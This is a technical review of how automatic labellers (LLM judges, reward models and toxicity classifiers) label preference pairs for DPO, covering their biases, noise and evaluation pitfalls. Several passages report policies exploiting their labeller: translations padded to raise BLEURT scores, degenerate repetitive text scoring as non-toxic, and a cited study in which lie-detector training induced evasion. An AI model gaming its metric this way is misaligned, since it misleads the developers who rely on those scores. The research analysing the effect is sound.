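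In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues prompted 21 general-purpose language models to act as judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgements. The table compares the judges' best results with those for reward models, including the best of the 24 models in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that keeps correctness equal and varies only style.

| Benchmark | What counts as correct | Chance | Best score | Source |
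|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | The right completion among four (average also includes a differently scored domain) | 25% | 84.1%, reward model | Malik and colleagues |
| PPE, human preferences | The completion a person preferred | 50% | 70.6%, reward model | Wang and colleagues |
| RMGAP, pairwise | The better match in style | 50% | 70.0%, reward model | *RMGAP* |
| MT-Bench, ties left out | The completion an expert preferred | 33–50%, depending on whether the judge may call a tie | 85.1%, prompted judge | Norman and colleagues |
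| JudgeBench | The objectively correct answer | 50% | 96.4%, prompted judge | Norman and colleagues |
| JudgeBench | The objectively correct answer | 50% | 73.4%, reward model | Wang and colleagues |

On JudgeBench, which covers subjects such as mathematics and coding, the best prompted judge is 23 points ahead of the best reward model. Some of that lead may come from differences in procedure between the two studies, since GPT-4o scored 66.7% in one and 59.8% in the other, but a 7-point difference is too small to close the gap. For pairs with a checkable answer, a strong prompted judge looks like the better labeller, though it is much more expensive.

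Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement flatters judges. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The low kappas reported for MT-Bench, 0.38 to 0.51, are inconsistent with the reported agreement. With the stated chance level of one third, an agreement of 0.85 gives a kappa of 0.78, but the reported kappa is about 0.48. The agreement figure may exclude ties while the kappa includes them. For DPO, the raw agreement without ties is more useful, because the training file can't record a tie.

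Benchmark scores also predict a reward model's performance better in some uses than in others. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and downstream performance when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. Picking the chosen completion for a DPO pair is a similar task. Benchmark scores are less closely linked to results after reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported in 2024 that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF.

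### Toxicity classifiers

Much of the research on errors in toxicity classifiers concerns Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 to score short texts from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

In an early audit from inside Jigsaw, Dixon and colleagues (2018) ran harmless sentences through the classifier and found that it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic merely because the sentence names an identity. Later studies found that Perspective also flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often. Sap and colleagues (2019) found the dialect problem in academic classifiers as well, so it isn't limited to one company's product. Perspective also misses some abuse. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10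 and the same insult in English 0.97, and it often fails to detect hatred that depends on background knowledge.

These errors are systematic, so more data won't cancel them. Suppose a prompt asks for a short biography, and one of two harmless completions mentions that its subject is gay. A classifier with the flaw Dixon and colleagues found will tend to mark that completion as rejected.

Gervais and colleagues (2025) compared scores from Jigsaw's Perspective classifier with people's judgements of incivility in tweets by members of Congress. They tried every possible cut-off and reported the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tweets that were uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier flagged. A perfect classifier gets 1, and the best cut-off gave 0.33. Jigsaw designed Perspective to measure something slightly different from incivility, so the low score reflects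 this mismatch as much as weaknesses in the classifier.

The error rates above can't be assumed to hold for a DPO dataset, because none of the audits compares a classifier's scores with human judgements of model-written completions. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rudeness likely to make people leave a discussion, and a completion often isn't part of one. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, according to a 2023 finding that Hartmann and colleagues cite. That is roughly 80 words, so two long completions that share those characters would get the same score.

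Developers also can't read the scores as probabilities. Jigsaw normalised them against an artificial dataset, half toxic and half not, so 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of readers would object. Soft labels that use the score as a probability are therefore unreliable. The scores also changed when Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a changelog. When Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection of text openings for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Retraining could therefore reverse which completion in a pair is labelled as preferred.

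Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and won't directly help users migrate. The announcement set February 2026 as the end of new usage requests, but existing users can still call Perspective as of October 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. These scores can be used for comparison but not to label new completions. They describe Detoxify as the most used open alternative. Detoxify was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

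### Position and length

A judge that reads two completions together can favour one because it comes first or second. Cheaper labellers, such as classifiers and reward models that score each completion separately, can't have this bias.

Norman and colleagues showed each pair to their judges in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 points of that, while Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, favoured one position 69% of the time. Qwen had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, meaning it gave nearly the same verdicts when it saw the same pairs in the same order again. Swapping the completions therefore exposes a bias that repeating the test in the same order would miss.

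Swapping the order of the two answers changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, across the 16 judges with this measurement. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%. Position seems to decide more verdicts when the judge can't detect a clear difference in content, though two of the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed their verdicts less often on the harder set. The damage to a DPO dataset depends on how the developer orders the answers. Shuffling them spreads the errors roughly at random, but if the larger model's answer always comes first, a position bias becomes a bias for or against that model's style.

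Length bias seems to be less of a problem, though the evidence is limited. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues rewrote GPT-4's instructions because it favoured long summaries. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict on MT-Bench, and found it was less than 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no relationship. However, they tried only one set of grading instructions and warn against generalising from it. The correlation also pools all the pairs, so it doesn't show whether a judge prefers the longer of two equally good answers.

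The results in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) suggest that a judge with a good average score can still make consistent mistakes of a particular kind. The study altered texts to test for twelve biases and scored each judge's susceptibility to each one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 83.9% accurate on the unaltered texts, but its susceptibility scores averaged 10.2 and ranged from 1.7 to 22.1. The study also lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top reward model on RewardBench 2, as highly susceptible to several of the biases.

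### Accuracy on close pairs

If labellers make most of their mistakes on near ties, a developer can remove many wrong labels by requiring a minimum score gap. Wang and colleagues offer a partial test. Their reward model produces 32 sampled scores for each completion instead of one, so it can estimate how often one completion would outscore the other. A result near half means that neither completion reliably scores higher. They ranked the pairs in RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, by this uncertainty and discarded the most uncertain first. Accuracy on the helpfulness pairs rose from 80.8% with every pair to 88.1% with only the most certain 70%.

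Subtracting their successive results gives the accuracy on each tenth that they discarded:

| Pairs, by the model's uncertainty | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain tenth | 56% | 53% |
| Next tenth | 64% | 66% |
| Next tenth | 71% | 71% |
| Remaining 70% | 88% | 79% |

The labels on the most uncertain tenth of pairs are little better than chance, so a developer loses almost nothing by dropping those pairs. But after Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the harmlessness pairs, 21% of the remaining labels were still wrong, and these made up more than half of the original errors. The model was confident in these wrong labels.

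This evidence comes from one model and measures closeness by that model's own uncertainty. A reader might see no difference in quality between two completions that the model rates far apart. *RMGAP* looks at the texts themselves. The best ordinary reward model got 65.9% of the benchmark's reasoning pairs right, about 7 points lower than on chat and safety. *RMGAP* suggests that mathematical derivations and code leave less room for differences in style, which makes the two completions harder to distinguish. That is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't vary how different the completions are while keeping the subject fixed.

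Using a minimum gap also assumes that equally good completions get similar scores. The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 tests this with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. A labeller does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. The Skywork model with the best overall average scored 81.2 on Ties, a smaller Skywork model scored 67.7, and a prompted judge scored 90.6. Labellers with low scores on Ties are poor candidates for a gap threshold, because their gaps partly reflect arbitrary preferences between equally good answers.

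Most benchmarks probably make labelling look easier than it is in a DPO project. Malik and colleagues, for example, built sets with one right completion and three wrong ones. A developer who samples several completions from the same policy will often get texts of nearly the same quality, so more of the pairs will resemble those in the top rows of the table above.

### When people disagree with each other

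All the accuracy figures for human preferences treat somebody's choice as correct, but on many pairs another person would have chosen differently. Wang and colleagues examined MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judge each pair, and found that people took opposite sides on overall preference in 45.6% of cases. They agreed much more on harmlessness, where their judgements were fully consistent in 87.1% of cases.

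Disagreement among readers limits the accuracy a labeller can score on a benchmark. Suppose readers split 75 to 25 on every pair, and the benchmark records one reader's choice. A labeller that always sides with the majority will match the record only 75% of the time, even though it is never wrong by the majority's standard. Two readers picked at random will agree even less often, on about 63% of pairs ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$). A labeller can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another simply by siding with the majority.

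That 63% is also the agreement rate that Wang and colleagues cite for Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. Real splits vary from pair to pair, but if two randomly drawn readers agree at that rate, no labeller could match a single reader on more than about 76% of pairs. Prompted models have a noise rate of roughly 30% on the same data, and at least 24 of those 30 points would remain even if the model always chose what most readers prefer.

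Results from successive OpenAI models fit such a ceiling. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 agreed with MT-Bench's experts on 83.2%, 83.0% and 83.6% of pairs, excluding ties. On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, the same models scored 66.7%, 75.1% and 81.2%. The later models were much better at identifying correct answers but agreed with the experts about as often, perhaps because the experts' disagreements with each other had already set the limit.

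Agreement with people is still useful for comparing labellers on the same pairs. If one reward model matches people's choices on 70.6% of PPE's pairs and another on 52.3%, disagreement among people can't explain the difference, because both models were compared with the same choices. But the percentage doesn't show whether a labeller's remaining disagreements are errors or consistently reflect the preferences of one group of readers.

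HelpSteer2 gives some support to the second possibility. Several people rate each completion in this dataset from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and Wang and colleagues found that 24.3% of completions received both low and high ratings. Ratings that far apart look more like readers wanting different things than small errors by readers who agree. A single human label per pair hides this disagreement. With several labels per pair, a developer can estimate the share of readers who prefer each completion and use it as the probability in a soft label.

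## Training runs that use a classifier's labels

Researchers have to train a policy on a classifier's labels and examine the policy's outputs to find out what it learned, because the classifier's noise rate doesn't show this.

Rafailov and colleagues used a classifier's labels in the paper that introduced DPO. They trained GPT-2 Large, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, to continue the first two to eight tokens of IMDb film reviews as positively as possible. They first fine-tuned it on IMDb reviews so that it wrote in the right style, then sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and scored them all with the sentiment classifier. They used all six pairs from each opening, 150,000 in total, without requiring a minimum gap between the two scores.

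In this first published use of classifier labels for DPO, they began with smaller default models. The default language model wrote poor text, and they found the default classifier's rewards "somewhat inaccurate", so they switched to a larger language model and a larger classifier. They give no figure for the inaccuracy.

The experiment compared DPO with several other training methods across 22 runs. For most methods, the runs differed in how close they kept the policy to the reference model. The DPO runs set $\beta$ to 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5. Every 100 training steps, Rafailov and colleagues measured the policy's average classifier score on test openings and its KL divergence from the reference model. They measured both because a policy can often raise its score just by moving further from the reference model. DPO reached the highest score at every level of KL divergence.

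One of the methods DPO beat on this task was a version of PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, that was trained on the classifier's actual scores. DPO did better even though its labels recorded only which text in each pair had scored higher, not by how much. But the two algorithms differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show how much DPO would have gained from soft labels.

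### When the labeller also grades

The classifier that labelled the IMDb pairs also supplied the final scores. Rafailov and colleagues call it the ground-truth reward, so the higher-scoring text is better by definition and the noise rate is zero. This suits their question of how efficiently DPO maximises a known reward, but it doesn't test whether a reader would find the reviews positive. If the classifier scores sarcastic praise as sincere, training teaches the policy to write sarcastic praise, and each example counts as a success in the final scores.

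A simple model gives an idea of how much this can matter. Suppose that a completion's score $s$ is its true quality $t$ plus an error $e$ that depends on the text. Suppose also that, among the reference model's completions, $t$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. Picking completions with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for errors in their favour. If the picked completions score $\Delta s$ above the average, their average gain in true quality is

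$$\Delta t = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,\Delta s$$

When the errors have a third of the variance of true quality, three-quarters of the gain is real. When the variances are equal, half of it is. The classifier reports the full $\Delta s$ in both cases. A second grader on the same scale, with unrelated errors, would report $\Delta t$ on average, and one that shares some of the first classifier's errors would report something in between. (The formula covers selection among texts that the reference model already writes. A trained policy can move beyond those, into text where the errors may be larger.)

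So a rise in the labeller's own score shows that DPO learned the labels. It says much less about whether the labels were right.

### A toxicity classifier compared with probes

Wehner and Fritz compared three sources of labels on the same task. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training, because the instruction-tuned version hardly ever wrote anything toxic. Each prompt asked the model to respond to a toxic comment from Civil Comments, a collection of public online comments. They paired the least toxic of five responses with the most toxic, and trained on 7,000 of the resulting 10,000 pairs.

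The toxicity classifier then scored responses to 100 held-out prompts, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic. The toxicity rate was 0.23 before training. Training lowered it to 0.11 with the classifier's labels, 0.14 with one probe's labels and 0.15 with the averaged output of ten probes.

On 100 prompts, those rates mean 23, 11, 14 and 15 toxic responses. The intervals below use the standard approximation for two independent samples.

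| Comparison | Difference in toxicity rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model and classifier labels | 12 points | 2 to 22 |
| Untrained model and one probe | 9 points | −2 to 20 |
| Untrained model and ten probes | 8 points | −3 to 19 |
| One probe and classifier labels | 3 points | −6 to 12 |
| Ten probes and classifier labels | 4 points | −5 to 13 |

Only the drop with classifier labels is clearly distinguishable from no change. Wehner and Fritz report that the probe-trained models produced 27–36% more toxic outputs than the classifier-trained one, but the difference is only three or four responses. A test would need about 1,900 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true toxicity rates of 0.11 and 0.14. If all the models answered the same prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison could narrow the intervals. But the intervals ignore variation between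 training runs, and each condition had only one random seed. Wehner and Fritz also warn that the results are noisy.

The choice of grader also favours the classifier's labels. One policy was trained directly on the preferences of the classifier that graded it, while the other two learned from that classifier only through the probes' training labels. Even a real gap of 3 points could therefore come from a closer match to the grader instead of better behaviour. Wehner and Fritz credit the classifier to the developers of Detoxify, which scores profanity as toxic whatever the tone. A policy that stopped swearing but remained contemptuous could therefore score well.

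Many of the training pairs probably had little toxicity on either side. If 23% of the sampled responses were toxic, as in the test of the untrained model, then all five responses would fall below the 0.5 threshold for about 27% of prompts ($0.77^5$), or more if toxic responses clustered on certain prompts. The pairing rule kept the pairs from these prompts, but the measured toxicity rate still fell by about half, so they didn't cancel the effect of the clearer pairs.

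*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that a lie detector's hit rate affected whether a model trained on its labels became honest, though much less under DPO than under reinforcement learning.

### Pairs selected with Perspective

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, used Perspective API to build pairs for training a "patch", a block of 50 artificial tokens that goes in front of every prompt. They did not change the language model's own parameters. Their prompts came from the most challenging part of *RealToxicityPrompts*.

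For each prompt, they sampled 25 responses from the original model and 25 from a teacher, a publicly available detoxified version of the same model. The teacher's least toxic response became the preferred text if Perspective scored it 0.5 or lower. The rejected text came from the original model, and its score had to differ from the preferred text's by more than 0.3.

They first trained the patch to imitate the teacher's responses (supervised fine-tuning), then trained it with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. The table gives the results on about 120 held-out prompts. A prompt counts towards the toxic rate if Perspective scores at least one of its 25 responses as toxic. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model, here Llama-2-7B, and higher values usually mean less fluent writing.

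| Model | Toxic rate: original | Toxic rate: patched | Toxic rate: teacher | Perplexity: original | Perplexity: patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 12.5% | 46.7% | 8.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 45.8% | 35.8% | 8.0 | 14.4 |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 9.1 | 12.6 |

This is a much stricter measure than Wehner and Fritz's toxicity rate. A model that wrote toxic text in 4% of its responses, independently each time, would fail on 64% of prompts. The toxic rate also fell on ATTAQ, a set of prompts not used in training, from 84.2% to 5.8% for Llama-2, from 80.8% to 17.5% for Llama-3 and from 75% to zero for Aya.

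The size of the Llama-2 result is uncertain. In the paper's experiment on combining patches, Arif and colleagues report a toxic rate of 43% for the toxicity patch on the same model, using 120 prompts with 25 responses each. Chance can't explain a 30-point difference from 12.5% on that many prompts, so the training or testing must have differed. Both rates are far below the original model's rate of nearly 100%, but the patch does much better than its teacher at 12.5% and only about as well at 43%.

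Most of the reduction in toxicity came from training on the preference pairs. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced fluent text but left toxicity close to the original level. After it, the model ranked the preferred text above the rejected text in only about half of the pairs, and that share rose only during DPO. DPO without supervised fine-tuning lowered toxicity but sharply raised perplexity. The labels' own contribution is less clear, because the preferred text always came from the teacher and the rejected text always came from the original model, so the policy could also have learned differences between the two sources that had nothing to do with toxicity.

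The comparison with the teacher is also weakened because Perspective both selected the pairs for the patch and graded the two models. Perspective can miss threats, as one of the printed examples shows. The prompt breaks off in the middle of a death threat, and in the teacher's continuation the speaker adds that they are "going to enjoy it". Perspective gave the continuation a score of only 0.017, presumably because it scored those words without the prompt. A mistake like this can make a menacing continuation the preferred text during labelling, and it counts the same continuation as a success during grading.

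Text can also get a low toxicity score because its quality has deteriorated. Arif and colleagues trained another patch to reduce gendered language, using pairs scored for gender bias. On Llama-2, this patch cut the toxic rate from 100% to zero, although its training didn't target toxicity. But the responses had become very repetitive, and the overlap between their three-word sequences rose from 0.044 to 0.575. Arif and colleagues warn against treating this as a real reduction in toxicity. They detected the problem because they also measured repetition and perplexity, which the toxicity classifier doesn't measure.

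For a third patch, which trains models to refuse harmful requests, they kept a pair only if Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled the teacher's response safe and the original model's response unsafe. They also used Llama Guard 3 to evaluate the result.

### Labels fixed before the text exists

The teachers in that study were trained on pairs labelled according to how each text was generated. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) built this dataset of 24,576 pairs for *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, to study what DPO changes inside GPT-2 Medium. They used sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The model generated the preferred continuation by taking the most probable token at each step, and generated the rejected one while being steered by a toxicity probe.

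The steering method, PPLM, finds the small change in the model's activations that would raise the probe's toxicity prediction fastest. It shifts the activations in that direction before the model produces each token. The resulting text tends to contain more of what the probe detects, but is still something the model might plausibly write.

Steering with a probe is easier than labelling with one. A labeller has to decide which of two ordinary samples is more toxic, and they may be almost equally harmless, whereas a steering probe only has to push one of them far enough towards toxicity. The probe was 94% accurate on held-out comments from a Jigsaw dataset of 561,808. The noise rate in the preference pairs depends on how often steering fails to make the rejected text more toxic than an unsteered continuation, so it isn't simply the probe's 6% error rate on those comments.

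Systematic errors are still possible. If the probe associates a harmless group of words with toxicity, the steering will put those words into the rejected texts, and DPO will train the policy to avoid them. Lee and colleagues found a hint of this when they used the probe to extract toxicity-related directions from GPT-2. One direction promoted strongly gendered words, including "girlfriends". They attribute this to the dataset and the language model. The steered texts may also be clumsier than the unsteered ones, in which case the policy could learn to avoid clumsy writing as well as toxicity.

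Training ended after about 6,000 pairs, when the loss on held-out pairs had stopped improving. Lee and colleagues graded the policy with Perspective instead of the probe, on 1,199 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The policy became slightly less fluent, with its perplexity on Wikipedia text rising from 21.7 to 23.3.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained four models on the same pairs and graded them with Detoxify. The last column is calculated from the log-perplexities they report on Wikipedia text.

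| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 112% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 28% |

On GPT-2 Medium, the score fell by 61% under Detoxify, compared with 54% under Perspective in the earlier run. The reduction therefore doesn't depend on one particular grader or model. However, the graders aren't fully independent, because Jigsaw made Perspective, and Detoxify and the steering probe were both trained on Jigsaw's annotated comments. If the annotators wrongly labelled a certain way of speaking as toxic, the steering and both graders could share the error.

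The higher perplexities also qualify the result. Training on the pairs, which GPT-2 Medium generated, barely affected that model's fluency but more than doubled Llama's perplexity. This may be because neither text in a pair resembles what Llama would have generated, but differences in the training settings could also be responsible.

In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Small on this dataset with several methods and scored the resulting models with Perspective. On the dataset's toxic examples, the model trained with DPO had an average toxicity of 0.151. The model trained with their own method, which makes the model's internal representations of toxic and harmless text harder to tell apart, averaged 0.096. The pairs and the grader were the same for both, so the difference comes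 from the training method.

### From English pairs to other languages

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) provides evidence that DPO teaches a policy something broader than avoiding a list of English swear words, which could be enough to satisfy all these graders. The researchers trained multilingual models on the same English pairs and tested them in 17 languages, with about 1,000 prompts that professionals had translated or written to elicit toxic text. For each prompt, the model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens. Perspective again scored the continuations, and a prompt counted as toxic if at least one scored 0.5 or more.

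After DPO on English text, mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, produced toxic output for 3.9% of prompts, down from 46.8%, averaged over the languages and five training seeds. A list of English words could not produce this drop across languages. Li and colleagues traced the effect to neurons that, in several languages, both respond to toxic prompts and promote toxic words. DPO made these neurons less active.

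The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved less, ending between 14.5% and 23.2%. Li and colleagues attribute this to training the larger models with small add-on weights, which left more than 98% of the parameters fixed. All the models also became less fluent. The perplexity of mGPT's continuations rose from 18.7 to 23.7, and a higher learning rate reduced toxicity further but raised perplexity more. Li and colleagues also ran knowledge and reasoning tests on BLOOM-7.1B in four languages, and its accuracy stayed about the same.

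Toxicity in mGPT fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's representations of these languages match its representation of English less closely, and they found that transfer was generally stronger where the match was closer. The Hindi figure also depends on Perspective, which can miss abuse in Hindi that it detects in English. Perspective could miss such abuse both before and after training, so the true change might be larger or smaller than the measured one.

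Transfer between languages is useful when the labels are correct, but a systematic error in the English pairs might also transfer, through the same shared neurons, to languages whose speakers had no part in the labelling.

### Scoring the same policy with other judges

An easy way to test whether a policy has merely learned its labeller's quirks is to save its outputs and score them again with different classifiers. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) did this for a toxicity experiment that used PPO instead of DPO. It compared standard PPO with versions that curate the training updates, over five seeds. The original scores came from a hate-speech detector built by DaNLP, a Danish-language project, and were worth checking because the task used English text. The new scores came from the reward model that had guided training and from two English toxicity classifiers trained on Jigsaw's data.

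Under all four judges, the curated versions ended with far lower toxicity than standard PPO for one of the study's two training targets, but stayed close to it for the other. The size of the advantage varied more between judges. One curated method reduced toxicity about fourfold under the Danish judge and about tenfold under the two English classifiers.

Human grading can change results in a similar way, as Rafailov and colleagues found when they tested summaries of Reddit posts. They compared three sets of summaries with those of a PPO model at its best setting, and recorded how often people and two versions of a GPT-4 judge preferred each set.

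| Summaries from | GPT-4, simple instructions | GPT-4, asked for concision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO with more random sampling | 13% | 12% | 17% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, but DPO narrowly lost to PPO when the simple GPT-4 judge graded them and won when people did. People had also labelled the preference pairs for this experiment. If a classifier had labelled them instead, the classifier's grades would be more likely than people's to favour DPO.

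## Experiments that vary the gap between the two scores

Suppose a sentiment classifier scores two film reviews at 0.999 and 0.99, and another two at 0.509 and 0.50. The scores in each pair differ by 0.009, but in log-odds the first pair differs by 2.3 and the second by 0.04. By the classifier's estimate, the first two reviews have a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of being negative, a tenfold difference, while the other two have chances of 49.1% and 50%. If log-odds behaved like Bradley-Terry rewards, the label on the first pair would be right 91% of the time and the label on the second 51%.

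A minimum gap therefore keeps different pairs depending on whether it is set in probability or log-odds. A minimum of 0.3 in probability excludes reviews scored at 0.999 and 0.72, which are 6.0 apart in log-odds, and admits reviews at 0.66 and 0.35, which are only 1.3 apart. A large log-odds gap near the end of the scale may still mean very little, because a classifier can be poor at ranking two texts from the same class, so log-odds aren't automatically the better choice. To check, a developer can ask people to compare a few hundred pairs with different gaps and find the gap at which their choices start to agree with the labels.

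The experiments in this section measure the gap in different units from a classifier's scores, such as standard deviations or points on a grading scale, so the pattern of their results is more likely to apply to a classifier than their specific thresholds.

### Adding near ties to DPO data

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of near ties by adding them to data that had none. They used BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual model, to sample 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence, and scored them with BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human one. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed the clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed the tied pair, with the higher-scoring one marked as chosen. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. A smaller French experiment had about 800 of each.

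The two scores in these tied pairs are almost identical. If the scores are normally distributed, the narrowest gap among 32 translations averages about 0.004 standard deviations, compared with about 4.1 for the widest. The experiment therefore tests labels that are close to random and provides little evidence about pairs with a modest gap.

A third experiment used summaries of Reddit posts, which came with human preferences but no scores. Chen and colleagues first trained a model with DPO on the whole dataset, then treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as the tie. That made about 15% of the pairs ties.

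Adding ties lowered the best result on all three tasks. The best BLEURT score fell from 67.1 to 66.6 on Chinese and from 76.5 to 76.4 on French. The best win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by a reward model, fell from 71.5% to 69.5%. The Chinese figures leave out one run that collapsed, described below. The losses are small and every run used the same random seed, so the French difference could easily be chance. The policies trained with ties also did worse at nearly every level of KL divergence, which is more convincing evidence. The best COMET score on Chinese fell too, from 81.3 to 80.6, and COMET was not used to label the Chinese pairs.

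Ties also kept the policy closer to the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.7, the KL divergence on Chinese was 44.1 without ties and 13.3 with them. The ideal margin on a tied pair is 0, so half of the training data kept the policy near the reference model.

This restraint was useful at a low $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and only clear pairs, the Chinese policy got its highest BLEURT score, 67.7, by writing long, repetitive translations about three times the length of the human ones. Its COMET score fell to 70.2, from 77.9 before DPO. Adding ties at the same $\beta$ reduced the length to 1.16 times that of the human translations and raised COMET to 80.0. The policy trained on clear pairs exploited a weakness in the labeller even though every pair had a wide gap and the labels came from a respected metric. A higher $\beta$ also prevented the collapse and gave better final scores, so a developer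 has little reason to keep ties just to restrain the policy.

Chen and colleagues also reversed the labels on all the tied summaries to test whether those labels held any information. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the policy trained on the original ties won 58.6% of comparisons and the one trained on reversed ties won 60.9%. The difference is about six of the 256 summaries, so reversing the labels had no detectable effect. The policy trained without the tied pairs won 63.7%.

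### Two losses that allow a tie

The Bradley-Terry model does not allow draws, so every DPO record must have a winner. Statisticians extended the model to cover draws in the 1960s and 1970s, and Chen and colleagues turned two of these extensions into loss functions.

Rao and Kupper (1967) supposed that a judge can't perceive a difference smaller than some threshold $\alpha$. In terms of the policy's margin $m_\theta$, the chosen completion wins with probability $\sigma(m_\theta - \alpha)$, loses with probability $\sigma(-m_\theta - \alpha)$, and ties otherwise. Davidson (1970) instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning:

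$$P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu\sqrt{P(\text{win})\,P(\text{loss})}$$

Chen and colleagues set $\alpha = \log 3$ and $\nu = 1$, so that two equally good completions tie half the time under either model. With that setting, Davidson's formulas simplify to

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(m_\theta/2)^2, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\,\sigma(m_\theta/2)\,\sigma(-m_\theta/2)$$

This would happen if two judges each made an independent Bradley-Terry comparison at half the margin and a split decision counted as a tie.

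| Margin | Rao-Kupper: win / tie / loss | Davidson: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 2 | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |
| 4 | 95% / 5% / 1% | 78% / 21% / 1% |

Each loss is $-\log P(\text{win})$ for a clear pair and $-\log P(\text{tie})$ for a tied one. The tie loss is the same whichever completion comes first, so the arbitrary label on a near tie has no effect. It also pulls the margin towards 0. On a tied pair with a margin of 2, ordinary DPO pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.12, while the Rao-Kupper loss pulls it down with a weight of 0.67 and the Davidson loss with 0.23.

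Chen and colleagues measured margins on 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied held-out pairs to see what the policies had learned. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of these margins for $\beta = 0.1$.

| Training | Margin on clear pairs | Margin on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper loss, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
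| Davidson loss, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The first row's average margin on ties is close to 0 only because large positive and negative margins cancel. Discarding ties produced a policy that strongly favours one translation in almost every close pair. A margin of 13 implies near-certainty that one translation is better, although BLEURT scored the two almost equally.

The new losses recovered most of the performance lost by adding ties, while staying closer to the reference model. On Chinese, both reached a BLEURT score of 67.1, the same as DPO on clear pairs, but at a KL divergence of 12 to 13 instead of about 29. On summaries, the Rao-Kupper loss won 68.0% at a divergence of 12, compared with 63.7% at a divergence of 10 for DPO on clear pairs. The new losses did not fully protect against a weak labeller, since one French run with the Davidson loss produced translations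 more than four times the human length. Chen and colleagues tried the new losses only on data with ties, and both losses also treat clear pairs differently from DPO, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the ties.

### Pairs at set distances apart

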